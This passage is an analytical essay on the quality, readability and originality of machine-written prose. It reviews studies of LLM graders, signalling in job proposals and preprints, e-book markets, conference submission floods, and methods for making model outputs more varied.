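Many studies of machine writing use another language model as the grader. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested how well such graders agree with people. They combined five collections of paired texts into a benchmark of 4,729 judgements. For each pair, the grader had to pick the text that human judges had preferred, so guessing would score 50 percent. Experts judged four of the collections, and members of the public judged the fifth.

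| Grader | Average over five collections | One collection of human–machine pairs | Pairs of human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 54.3% | 39.5% | 67.3% |
| o1 | 51.7% | 25.8% | 68.7% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| Pangram, a detector of machine text | 65.0% | 100.0% | 47.3% |
| Model trained on experts' edits | 74.3% | 99.8% | 67.3% |

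Pangram identified the text the experts preferred in every human–machine pair in the middle column just by choosing the one that looked less like machine output. The experts must therefore have preferred the human text in all of these pairs, and GPT-4o must have chosen the machine text in more than 90 percent of them.

The best grader was a small model trained on edits. Professional writers had revised 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, and Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of these to train the model to score the revised version above the draft. Its scores matched nine other writers' rankings of new texts on 66 percent of comparisons, and on 72.2 percent of those where its scores differed by more than one point out of ten. On pairs judged by members of the public, it did no better than guessing (51 percent). A model trained on experts' edits learns what experts consider good, which may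 differ from what other readers like.

The edits removed clichés and needless explanation, so this grader penalises stock phrases. It is less clear whether it also rewards new ideas, but one test suggests that it responds to content. Chakrabarty and colleagues had models write passages based on 50 excerpts by award-winning authors, using either a 30-word summary or a 150- to 200-word description of each. The models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10 with the summaries, and the newest models reached about 7 with the detailed descriptions.

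More original content from a person seems to have raised the judged quality here. The detailed descriptions may also have made the passages resemble the published excerpts in other ways. The authors' own excerpts scored 8.9, but their lead comes partly from how the grader was trained. For this test, the researchers had retrained it on extra paragraphs and given those by award-winning authors the maximum score.

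All the models in the benchmark are now old, but the problem remains. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers preferred human translations of fiction, while every automatic measure, including language models used as judges, favoured the machine translations. Quality scores from a model therefore need checking against human readers' judgments, and this includes GPT-4.1 mini's strong preference for post-trained models' stories in Karouzos and colleagues' study.

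### Is machine prose easy to read?

The argument against fluent machine prose assumes that the prose is in fact fluent. It is almost always grammatical, but readers have begun to complain that they find it hard to follow. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for constructions that earlier research had linked to difficult reading:

- clauses without an optional "that", as in "the clock the school ignored"
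- three or more nouns in a row, as in "hall clock repair budget"
- nouns used as verbs, as in "whiteboard the problem"
- lifeless subjects with verbs that usually need a living one, as in "the clock refuses to help"
- long distances between words that depend on each other grammatically
- pairs of words that rarely occur together

They collected casual conversations, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The human comparison texts were film and television subtitles for conversation, posts from a question-and-answer site for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring student essays.

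All nine leading models used rare word pairs more often than the student essays did, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that usually describe living things. The essays were the only human baseline for these two features. Most of the models also put more distance between grammatically linked words, stacked more nouns and, in conversation, left "that" out of more clauses. The human baseline for conversation is only a loose match because it comes from film dialogue, and film characters seldom explain the costs of renting a home, one of the topics.

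Clark and colleagues therefore added a second comparison, in which software translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model probably had a more ordinary way to express the same thing. Most of the difficult features became rarer. Translation software tends to choose common wording, so some of this change would happen with any text. But translation alone would not explain why the effects were small or absent in the older Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3, or why they grew within the Olmo family from the base model to the assistant to the reasoning model.

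The effects were weaker in essays. The round trip left the distances between related words unchanged or slightly longer, and significantly changed the number of stacked nouns for only two models. Clark and colleagues suggest that models compress their language more in long exchanges than in reply to a single request. A letter written in reply to one request may therefore be easier to read than what a programmer gets after an hour of messages.

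Their explanation for the difficult style is that developers now train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a correct answer earns a reward whether or not anyone can follow the wording. If long answers also cost something, a model has a reason to drop words that help a reader. Suppose two sentences are equally correct, and the short one saves $\Delta$ tokens. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per token and a pull of strength $\beta$ towards the starting model, the best solution is

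$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

This is the same calculation as for typicality bias in preference training, with brevity in place of familiarity. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.04, being one token shorter multiplies the short sentence's relative probability by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.

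To test the idea, Clark and colleagues trained a small model to turn lists of facts into sentences. With a length penalty and no pull towards the starting model, it left out the optional "that" more than 98 percent of the time. It also began to drop the word from constructions that this training had not covered, such as "sure that", but three of four unrelated constructions did not change. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce such habits, but not that one did so in commercial models. The habits are also avoidable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

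Clark and colleagues did not test readers, so they could not measure how much these features slow reading. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of people's eye movements to predict how long readers spend on each word. They then applied it to 496 news articles and to versions that GPT-5.6 Terra had rewritten with instructions to keep all the facts.

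| Measure | Average change after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Predicted reading time per word | +1.57% |
| Number of words | −2.66% |
| Predicted total reading time | −1.19% |
| Word length | +6.06% |
| Average frequency of the words | −7.61% |
| Unpredictability of words in context | −6.51% |

The rewritten articles had slightly longer predicted reading times per word but slightly shorter ones overall because they contained fewer words. These differences are small compared with the prediction model's errors, which averaged about 15 milliseconds per word on new texts, while the rewriting added only 3.5. Averaging over many articles cancels random errors, but it would not cancel a systematic error specific to machine prose. Miletić and Falk, in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, also found longer and more complex words after models had improved 3,000 passages from scientific papers.

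The words in the rewritten articles were rarer in English as a whole but easier to predict from what came before. "Fosters" is less common than "helps", but few readers would be surprised to find it before "a sense of belonging". Clark and colleagues' unusual word pairs seem to conflict with this result, but the two studies used different kinds of text and different measures. Clark and colleagues counted a pair as unusual if it was missing from a collection of ordinary text, while Cekini and colleagues used another language model to measure how predictable each word was, given everything before it.

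On this evidence, machine prose can become harder to read without saying anything new. "Whiteboard the clock issue" is less fluent than "discuss the clock" but makes no further claim, which a simple trade-off between fluency and originality would not predict.

### A correlation created by selection

Suppose that quality and originality are independent, and that a text is equally likely to be high or low in each. If an editor rejects only the texts that are low in both, quality and originality will seem to conflict among the texts that remain.

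| Quality | Originality | Share before selection | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| High | Low | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Low | High | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Low | Low | 1/4 | 0 |

Among the texts that remain, every badly written one is original, because the editor would otherwise have rejected it. Only half of the well-written ones are original. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, both averages are 2/3 and the average product is 1/3. The covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9, and each variance is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The correlation is therefore

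$$r = \frac{-1/9}{2/9} = -0.5$$

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. If a share $p$ of all texts has high quality and a share $q$ has high originality, the same steps give

$$r = -\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$$

The illusion of a trade-off is strongest when good writing and originality are both rare. If only a fifth of texts are well written and a fifth are original, the correlation between the two after selection is −0.8. If a model makes 95 percent of texts well written and a fifth are still original, the correlation weakens to −0.2.

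Editors, search engines and friends' recommendations filter much of what people read. This selection could explain some of the impression that polished writers have little to say and original ones write badly. Reading the rejected texts as well would show how much of the impression it explains. Selection cannot explain results from experiments that score every text, such as Doshi and Hauser's comparison of stories.

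### When a mannerism is everywhere

A second explanation is that a reader's judgment of a text depends on what else they have read. Suppose one in fifty letters by human writers ends with a question to the reader. Someone who reads 20 letters a week would see this ending about twice in five weeks. If a model then writes half the letters and ends half of those this way, the same reader would see it about five times a week. The reader may come to hate the ending even though no letter is worse than it would have been before.

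The blog post *keep them short* describes this kind of fatigue. Its writer used to read long posts without hesitation, but now starts skimming after two paragraphs unless they trust the author not to use a model. The writer admits that people may have written some of the skimmed posts. This is one person's account, and it describes a suspicion of AI use that goes beyond boredom with a phrase.

Research on fluency complicates this explanation, because repetition often makes people like things more. For readers to tire of a mannerism, familiarity would have to turn into boredom at some point, or readers would have to learn that the mannerism usually accompanies empty text. An experiment could test for fatigue by having one group read 30 letters by the same model over several weeks while another group reads 30 letters by different people. Both groups would then rate the same new letter by the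 model, so a lower rating from the first group would be due to exposure. Most experiments cannot detect this fatigue because each judge reads only a few texts.

### Whether readers notice only the bad examples

The commenter on Mills's essay objected that people know only the machine prose they recognise. If so, their impression of it can be badly wrong. Suppose that half of 100 machine-written posts are good, and that readers recognise 80 percent of the bad ones but only 10 percent of the good ones. They will identify 45 posts, of which 40 are bad, and conclude that about nine in ten machine-written posts are bad. They will also assume that people wrote the 45 good posts they missed, which will improve their opinion of human writers.

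Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found a similar pattern with pictures. In a public online test, 11,123 people guessed whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and were asked to name a favourite. People tended to believe that a human had made their favourite, whether or not one had. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-generated favourite. Chen also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who had written them. People again tended to believe that humans had written the poems they rated more highly, although the AI poems received higher ratings than the human ones.

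The link does not show whether readers take their enjoyment of a poem as evidence that a person wrote it, or enjoy the poem more because they already suspect that a person did. Either way, impressions from everyday reading are a poor guide to how good machine writing is on average.

Blind comparisons avoid the problem because readers judge every text without knowing its source. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, and three language models write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The 28 writers and 131 ordinary readers then compared human and machine passages in pairs.

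When the models had only instructions and examples, the expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7 percent of the time. After the models were further trained on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine passage 62 percent of the time. Ordinary readers consistently preferred the machine passages, often citing flow, clarity and being "easier to follow", as research on processing fluency would predict. The experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives.

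*Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that ordinary readers in a larger experiment struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI stories higher, at least until they learned who had written them. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian report on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the number of participants as 1,682 and adds that the AI stories did especially well when readers wrongly attributed them to a person.

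Labeling a story as written by a human or by AI does not always measurably change its ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), stories received an average rating of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment had only about 250 participants, so it could have missed a modest penalty for the AI label.

These results contradict the claim that readers always recognise machine prose and dislike it. They are weaker evidence about originality, because Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers and models were imitating existing authors, and none of these comparisons tested whether a text contained a novel claim. A reader may prefer the smoother of two letters about the clock without noticing that it no longer makes the pupil's point.

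Readers of short passages also have little time to become annoyed by a mannerism. In the study of literary translation, people read about 8,000 words of a book in both a human and a machine translation. They often found the machine version readable and could not identify it reliably, but they still preferred the human one. Only two readers judged each book, so the result is tentative. Since both versions told the same story, the preference must have come mainly from the wording.

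## What changes when fluent text costs almost nothing

Judges in an experiment read whole texts because researchers ask them to. Other readers usually decide after a few sentences whether to keep reading, and fluency used to help them decide because it took effort. A pupil needed most of an evening to write a clear letter about a hall clock, and few pupils would have spent that long if they had nothing to say about the clock.

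### Fluency as a signal

Economists call a clue of this kind a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, a signal is informative when it is harder for some people to obtain than for others. Employers can infer from a diploma that a student is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because weaker students would have found it too hard to earn. If anyone could print a diploma at home, employers could no longer use it to judge ability.

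Suppose 30 percent of the letters that reach the school newspaper have substance, which here means that a reader who finished them would think the time well spent. Of these letters, 80 percent are fluent, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The probability that a fluent letter has substance is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

Someone who reads only fluent letters therefore does about twice as well as someone who picks letters at random. If pupils start using a language model, and the fluent shares rise to 95 and 90 percent, the probability falls to

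$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.285}{0.915} \approx 0.31$$

The newspaper receives as many letters with substance as before, but choosing the fluent ones is now hardly better than choosing at random.

Fluency and substance are still positively correlated, though. If a share $p$ of letters has substance, and the fluent shares are $a$ among those letters and $b$ among the rest, the covariance of substance and fluency is

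$$p(1-p)(a-b)$$

In the example, $a-b$ falls from 0.6 to 0.05, and the correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.08. Making fluent text easier to produce can reduce $a-b$ to zero, but the correlation becomes negative only if empty letters are fluent more often than letters with substance.

Clumsy letters could become more likely than fluent ones to have substance if pupils with little to say used the model more than those with something to say. Suppose 95 percent of letters written with the model are fluent, whatever they contain, while unaided letters are fluent at the old rates. If 20 percent of pupils with something to say use the model and 90 percent of the others do, the probability that a letter has substance is 0.29 if it is fluent and 0.37 if it is clumsy. Good writers could cause the same reversal by making their prose clumsier to show that they wrote it themselves.

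### Job proposals

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines how such a signal lost value on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal, much like a cover letter. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that lets some paying members generate a proposal with one click.

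A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the particular job. Galdin and Silbert removed the points for tailoring from any proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker. They measured effort by the time between opening the job description and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. They also estimated how much a worker would have had to cut the price to gain the same advantage as a better proposal gave.

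| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a better proposal (one standard deviation) | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation on the site (one standard deviation) | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average applications considered per job | about 12 | about 17 |

The later dollar values come from applications after March 2024, when employers had had time to adjust. They still preferred better-tailored proposals, so the signal had weakened but not reversed.

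Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually got a higher score and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, time spent still predicted good work, but the score no longer did. Proposals written with the site's own tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones that took longest tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, but employers could learn less about a worker from the differences between proposals.

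The signal that lost value here was evidence that a worker had read and understood the job. Employers paid for that evidence before ChatGPT, but even then they showed no detectable willingness to pay for the part of the score that covered clear English, a professional tone, and mentions of relevant skills and experience. A model can now produce the same evidence for a worker who hasn't read or understood the job.

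Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without any informative proposals. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The actual market has not changed that much, because proposals still have some influence on hiring. Language models also made coding easier, which may have changed how much employers care about who does the job.

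### Complex writing in research papers

The link between writing and merit reversed in one large study of science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three archives. To identify AI-assisted papers, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5.

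They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 51 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, while one with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign, so a higher score means longer sentences and words. Their measure is closer to the opposite of fluency, but academic readers have often taken complex prose as a sign of expertise.

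Among papers without detected AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to. The pattern held in all three archives after adjusting for field and month. It also held for reviewers' scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Promotional language showed the same reversal.

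Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak science. If models had only made complex writing easier to produce, the link between complexity and quality would have weakened but not reversed, so something else must differ between the papers. Perhaps the model wrote most of the text in the most complex abstracts, and authors with weaker results leave more of the writing to it. The detection method would strengthen this pattern because it tends to miss authors who edit a model's text heavily, so the flagged papers would come disproportionately from people who took less care.

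Reviewers may also have recognised the style and disliked it. Publication and review scores both depend on reviewers, so neither can distinguish weaker science from prose that annoyed them. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship.

### More papers, the same committee

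A large increase in weak texts will displace novel ones only if people stop writing novel work, editors stop selecting it, or readers stop finding it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions each year in 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, it listed 1,665 papers for its 2027 edition. Some may since have dropped out, because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors missed a later video deadline. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to another conference, ICLR, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

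These figures do not show that novel results have become rarer. STOC's organisers expect many more mediocre papers, but they also say that AI makes it easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. Unlike the polished letter that lost its claim about the clock, a paper produced this way may contain a new theorem that its authors cannot explain.

The greater risk is at the selection stage. Suppose 100 of 800 submissions contain an important result, and the committee accepts 150 papers, including 80 of those 100. Then 865 more papers arrive, none of them important, and the committee has to require a higher score because it still has only 150 places. If reviewers' scores follow bell curves and reviewers are as accurate as before, the committee will now accept only about 69 of the 100 important papers. Reviewers would also have less time for each paper, so the actual number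 would probably be lower.

If 50 of the additional papers were important, the committee would accept about 95 important papers in all, up from 80. But each important paper's chance of acceptance would fall from 80 percent to 63 percent. The conference could therefore improve while rejecting more important papers.

STOC has limited each author to five submissions, put authors' names on their papers and made the papers public. It also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work, though authors may use AI to prepare the slides. In Spence's terms, the video is a promising signal to replace polished prose, because explaining a proof takes much less effort if one understands it. But the requirement can also exclude novel work, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

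### More books, smaller shares

The e-book market offers better evidence on whether people stop writing. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* estimates that new releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon said its internal figures show less growth but would not share them, according to a news report quoted by FlowingData (2026).

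In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran an AI-text detector on over 50,000 e-books from a sample of more than 330,000. The share containing AI text rose from roughly zero in 2022 to more than 60 percent during 2025. Books with AI text received about 61 percent fewer customer ratings than other books from the same category and month, which suggests that far fewer people read them.

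Most of that gap reflects which authors use AI. New authors, and those whose earlier books had attracted few readers, were more likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, 35 to 40 percent of the gap remained.

Average quality can fall while the number of good books rises. If 10 of 100 new books are good one year and 15 of 300 the next, the share of good books has halved, but readers have five more of them. Reimers and Waldfogel found something similar for books with moderate numbers of readers. The number and popularity of books without AI text stayed about the same, and authors who had published before language models have released more books since. A later version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that these authors' output without AI stayed stable, so AI does not seem to have stopped established authors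 from writing so far.

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimate that AI books made readers about 7 percent better off in 2025. The positive sign follows from the type of model they used. In its simplest form, the benefit to readers is proportional to

$$\ln\left(1 + \sum_j e^{\delta_j}\right)$$

where $\delta_j$ is the appeal of book $j$. Each new book adds a positive term, so a larger catalogue can never make readers worse off. The model has no cost for searching through 300,000 new titles a month, and that cost is what people who worry about a flood of text have in mind.

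*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at competition more directly by matching the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, to daily sales. Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of the sample but earned only 11.3 percent of the revenue in the period around their release. From early 2023 to early 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold.

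Those growth figures are less dramatic than they look because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts with a nearly empty catalogue. Even at a constant rate of release, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold by early 2026, and older titles would probably have pulled down average revenue.

A fairer comparison uses only advance orders and the first 90 days of sales. Revenue per selling title fell in six of eight genres between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived latest and revenue for books without it rose by 35 percent. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from others, but tastes and advertising may also have changed differently across genres.

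Both studies can be right. Authors may earn less per book but keep writing, at least for a few years, and genre fiction may suffer more than books in general. Neither study measured whether the books that lost readers were more original than those that gained them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues searched successful books for rare expressions that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Among top sellers, books with substantial AI text contained more of these borrowed expressions than books with none. The overlap rose with revenue for books with substantial AI text, but not for books without AI text. Commercial success and original wording may therefore conflict within AI-written fiction, though borrowed expressions are weak evidence of whether a plot is new.

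Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied images in a marketplace for creative goods and found that generative AI crowded out other work, while the variety and quality of what was on sale increased. AI can evidently displace human creators without making the market as a whole more uniform, even though the texts of AI-assisted writers tend to become more alike in experiments.

### Turning to known names

If a stranger's fluent letter is less likely to have substance than before, readers may turn to writers they already trust. Suppose half of a newspaper columnist's columns have substance. In the earlier example, a fluent letter from an unknown pupil had a 63 percent chance of having substance, so it was a better choice than a column. Once that chance falls to 31 percent, a reader with time for only one text should choose the column. The pupil who noticed the conversations under the clock then loses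 a reader, even though the letter is just as good.

Kusumegi and colleagues predict a similar change in science, where editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. The Freelancer.com figures fit this prediction: the value of a better reputation rose by 65 percent, while that of a better proposal fell. Part of the rise reflects a wider spread of reputations, because more applicants were newcomers. The share of applications that employers considered also fell by about 14 percentage points, although they considered more in total.

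AI tools may lead researchers to newer and less cited work. Kusumegi and colleagues studied visitors to the preprint archive arXiv after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. They compared people who arrived through Bing with people who arrived through Google. After the change, Bing users opened books 26 percent more often than the comparison predicted, and the papers they opened were newer and less cited. Researchers who began using AI to write also cited slightly newer work, with no shift towards famous papers.

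AI search may therefore help unknown authors find readers, even as AI writing makes their prose less useful for judging their work. A researcher can benefit when a search tool suggests an obscure paper on their topic, but an editor with hundreds of manuscripts still needs a quick way to choose among them.

### Writers with ideas but weak prose

Fluency was never a fair test of substance. In the original example, a fifth of the letters with substance were clumsy, so a reader who chose only fluent letters would have missed them. With the model's help, only a twentieth are clumsy. This helps pupils who have something to say but spell poorly or are still learning English.

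The size of the effect depends on how much people read. Suppose the newspaper receives 100 letters and a reader picks ten of the fluent ones at random. Before pupils start using the model, 38 letters are fluent, so each of those has a 26 percent chance of being read, and a clumsy letter has none. Afterwards, about 92 letters are fluent, and each has an 11 percent chance. The reader now finds an average of 0.5 letters with substance by pupils who would have written clumsily without help, but the number by pupils who already wrote well falls from 6.3 to 2.6. The reader would need to read about twice as many letters to find as much substance as before.

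This calculation holds only if the model keeps the pupil's claim. If the polishing removes the point about the clock, the pupil is more likely to be read but no longer has anything new to tell the reader.

Scientists who write English as a second language seem to benefit. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated how much authors' output rose after their first detected use of AI, compared with similar authors who had not used it. The increase was between 43 and 89 percent, depending on the preprint archive, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24 and 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names and employers are only a rough guide to first language. Researchers may also adopt AI when they already have several papers to finish, which would make its effect look larger. More preprints also do not necessarily mean more novel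 claims or more readers.

The measures that replace fluency as a signal could take away some of this gain. STOC lets authors use a model to correct their grammar and improve clarity without disclosing it, which helps mathematicians who write English slowly. But they must then explain the paper on camera, and reviewers may reject it solely because they find the talk hard to follow.

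## Which methods raise originality without losing quality

Researchers have tried several methods for making a model's texts more original. A method is evidence against a fixed trade-off between originality and quality only if it raises one score without lowering the other on the same texts. Most of the studies measure how much a model's answers to one request differ from each other, which is easier than checking whether any of them is new.

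### Asking for several answers at once

When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three gave the same one. Their remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for several answers in one reply, usually five, with a probability for each, and then draws one. The user can also skip the most common answers by asking only for those with probabilities below 0.10.

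A model asked this way for a letter about the hall clock might offer "repair the clock" at 0.50, "pupils should be more punctual" at 0.25, "buy a digital clock" at 0.15, "let pupils vote on it" at 0.07 and "leave it broken" at 0.03. Drawing by these probabilities would select "leave it broken" 3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if all five ideas had an equal chance.

*Verbalized Sampling* argues that the method works by changing what counts as a typical reply. If a prompt asks for one joke, the typical reply is the most typical joke, but if it asks for several jokes with probabilities, the typical reply is a set that resembles the range in the model's training text. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this second way, the stated probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (the Kullback-Leibler divergence,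 which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.12). Direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method's answers were on average 1.6 to 2.1 times as far apart in embedding distance as answers to direct requests. The paper also reports a 25.7 percent improvement in human evaluation scores, but people rated only how different two texts were, on a scale from 1 to 4, and not their quality.

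| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The 25.7 percent figure matches the gain for poems. Verbalized Sampling's other headline result, recovering 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, also comes from poems, and from only one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Its base model scored 45.4 percent for diversity. After preference training, the model scored 10.8 percent when asked directly and about 30 percent with Verbalized Sampling.

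Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the quality of the texts. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions in which the model reasoned first, or gave its answers over several turns, improved both quality and variety in the larger models. By these grades, then, the larger models can write with more quality and variety than they do when given ordinary requests.

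Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list rather than from stating probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that models gave the most varied answers when a single prompt asked for all of them, instead of one or two at a time. In the ratings for jokes, a plain list accounted for 1.10 of the 1.18 points gained. A model writing a list has its earlier jokes in context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. For stories, though, the plain list barely helped, so stating probabilities could still be useful for longer texts.

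Switching models between requests can also give a better trade-off between quality and originality than using any one model. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from each of 18 open models and scored each set by the combined quality of its distinct answers. On requests from real users, the model with the highest average score was one of the smallest, with a billion parameters. It gave 42.6 distinct answers per request with an average quality of 2.9, while choosing the best model for each request would have given 38.8 with an average quality of 4.4. That choice requires knowing the results in advance, but software trained to predict the best model achieved about a quarter of the possible gain in the combined score.

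A set of answers can be varied without any of them being new. A list of all fifty states is as varied as possible but gives an American reader no new information. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* states that "diversity does not require high levels of creativity". Verbalized Sampling can show a pupil the idea of leaving the clock broken, but the pupil still has to recognize that it is better than the other four ideas.

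### Rewarding answers that differ

Prompting can compensate for a model's narrow range of outputs, but it doesn't change the model. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a study of book reviews and code, found that simple changes to prompts and sampling were not enough to restore variety, and suggested that post-training was the likely cause. Several newer methods therefore change the training.

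In ordinary reinforcement learning, each answer earns a reward for its own quality, and nothing discourages a model from repeating it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which scores answers in groups. The model answers each request six times, each time after an instruction that gives it a numbered role, such as "role 3". Apart from penalties for excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting, the reward for answer $i$ is

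$$r_i = \lambda_q\, q_i + \lambda_d\, g_i \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos\theta_{ij}}{2}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality reward for answer $i$, $\cos\theta_{ij}$ is the embedding similarity between answers $i$ and $j$, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so poor answers get no credit for being different. Because of the minimum, each answer's credit for variety depends on the answer most similar to it. If five letters recommend repairing the clock in similar words and a sixth recommends leaving it broken, only the sixth gets much credit for variety.

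The threshold comes from the scores of five answers that the original model gave to the same request. It equals the lowest score plus a fraction of the difference between the average and the highest. If the scores were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction were one half, the threshold would be 3.5. An answer could then score below the original model's average and still earn credit for variety, although the quality term would still favour better answers.

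The researchers trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts, a fifth of them open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. They also tested it on creative requests, on forming hypotheses from data, and on inventing a title and abstract for a future research paper. The table shows the results before and after training, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

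| Task | Average distance between answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Creative requests, no reasoning | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Hypotheses, no reasoning | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Future papers, no reasoning | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| Creative requests, with reasoning | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Hypotheses, with reasoning | 0.164 → 0.875 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| Future papers, with reasoning | 0.136 → 0.194 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

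Variety rose in every row, but quality rose only in the first. The paper's claim that MoDA outperforms other methods on both measures rests on a different comparison. The paper measured variety in answers to Infinity-Chat requests, using roles, but measured quality by accuracy on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, without using roles. High accuracy on those tests doesn't mean that the varied answers were good.

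One of the paper's examples shows how a model can satisfy such a reward and still repeat itself. When prompted for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model produced *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model produced six different books, but four had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

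The gate is still useful. Rewarding variety alone produced the most varied answers, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Rewarding quality alone made its answers less varied than those of the untrained model given the same roles. Adding the two rewards together worked only with the right weights.

Franceschelli and Musolesi score the two qualities without a separate judge. In *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), their score for a text $y$ written in response to a request $x$ is

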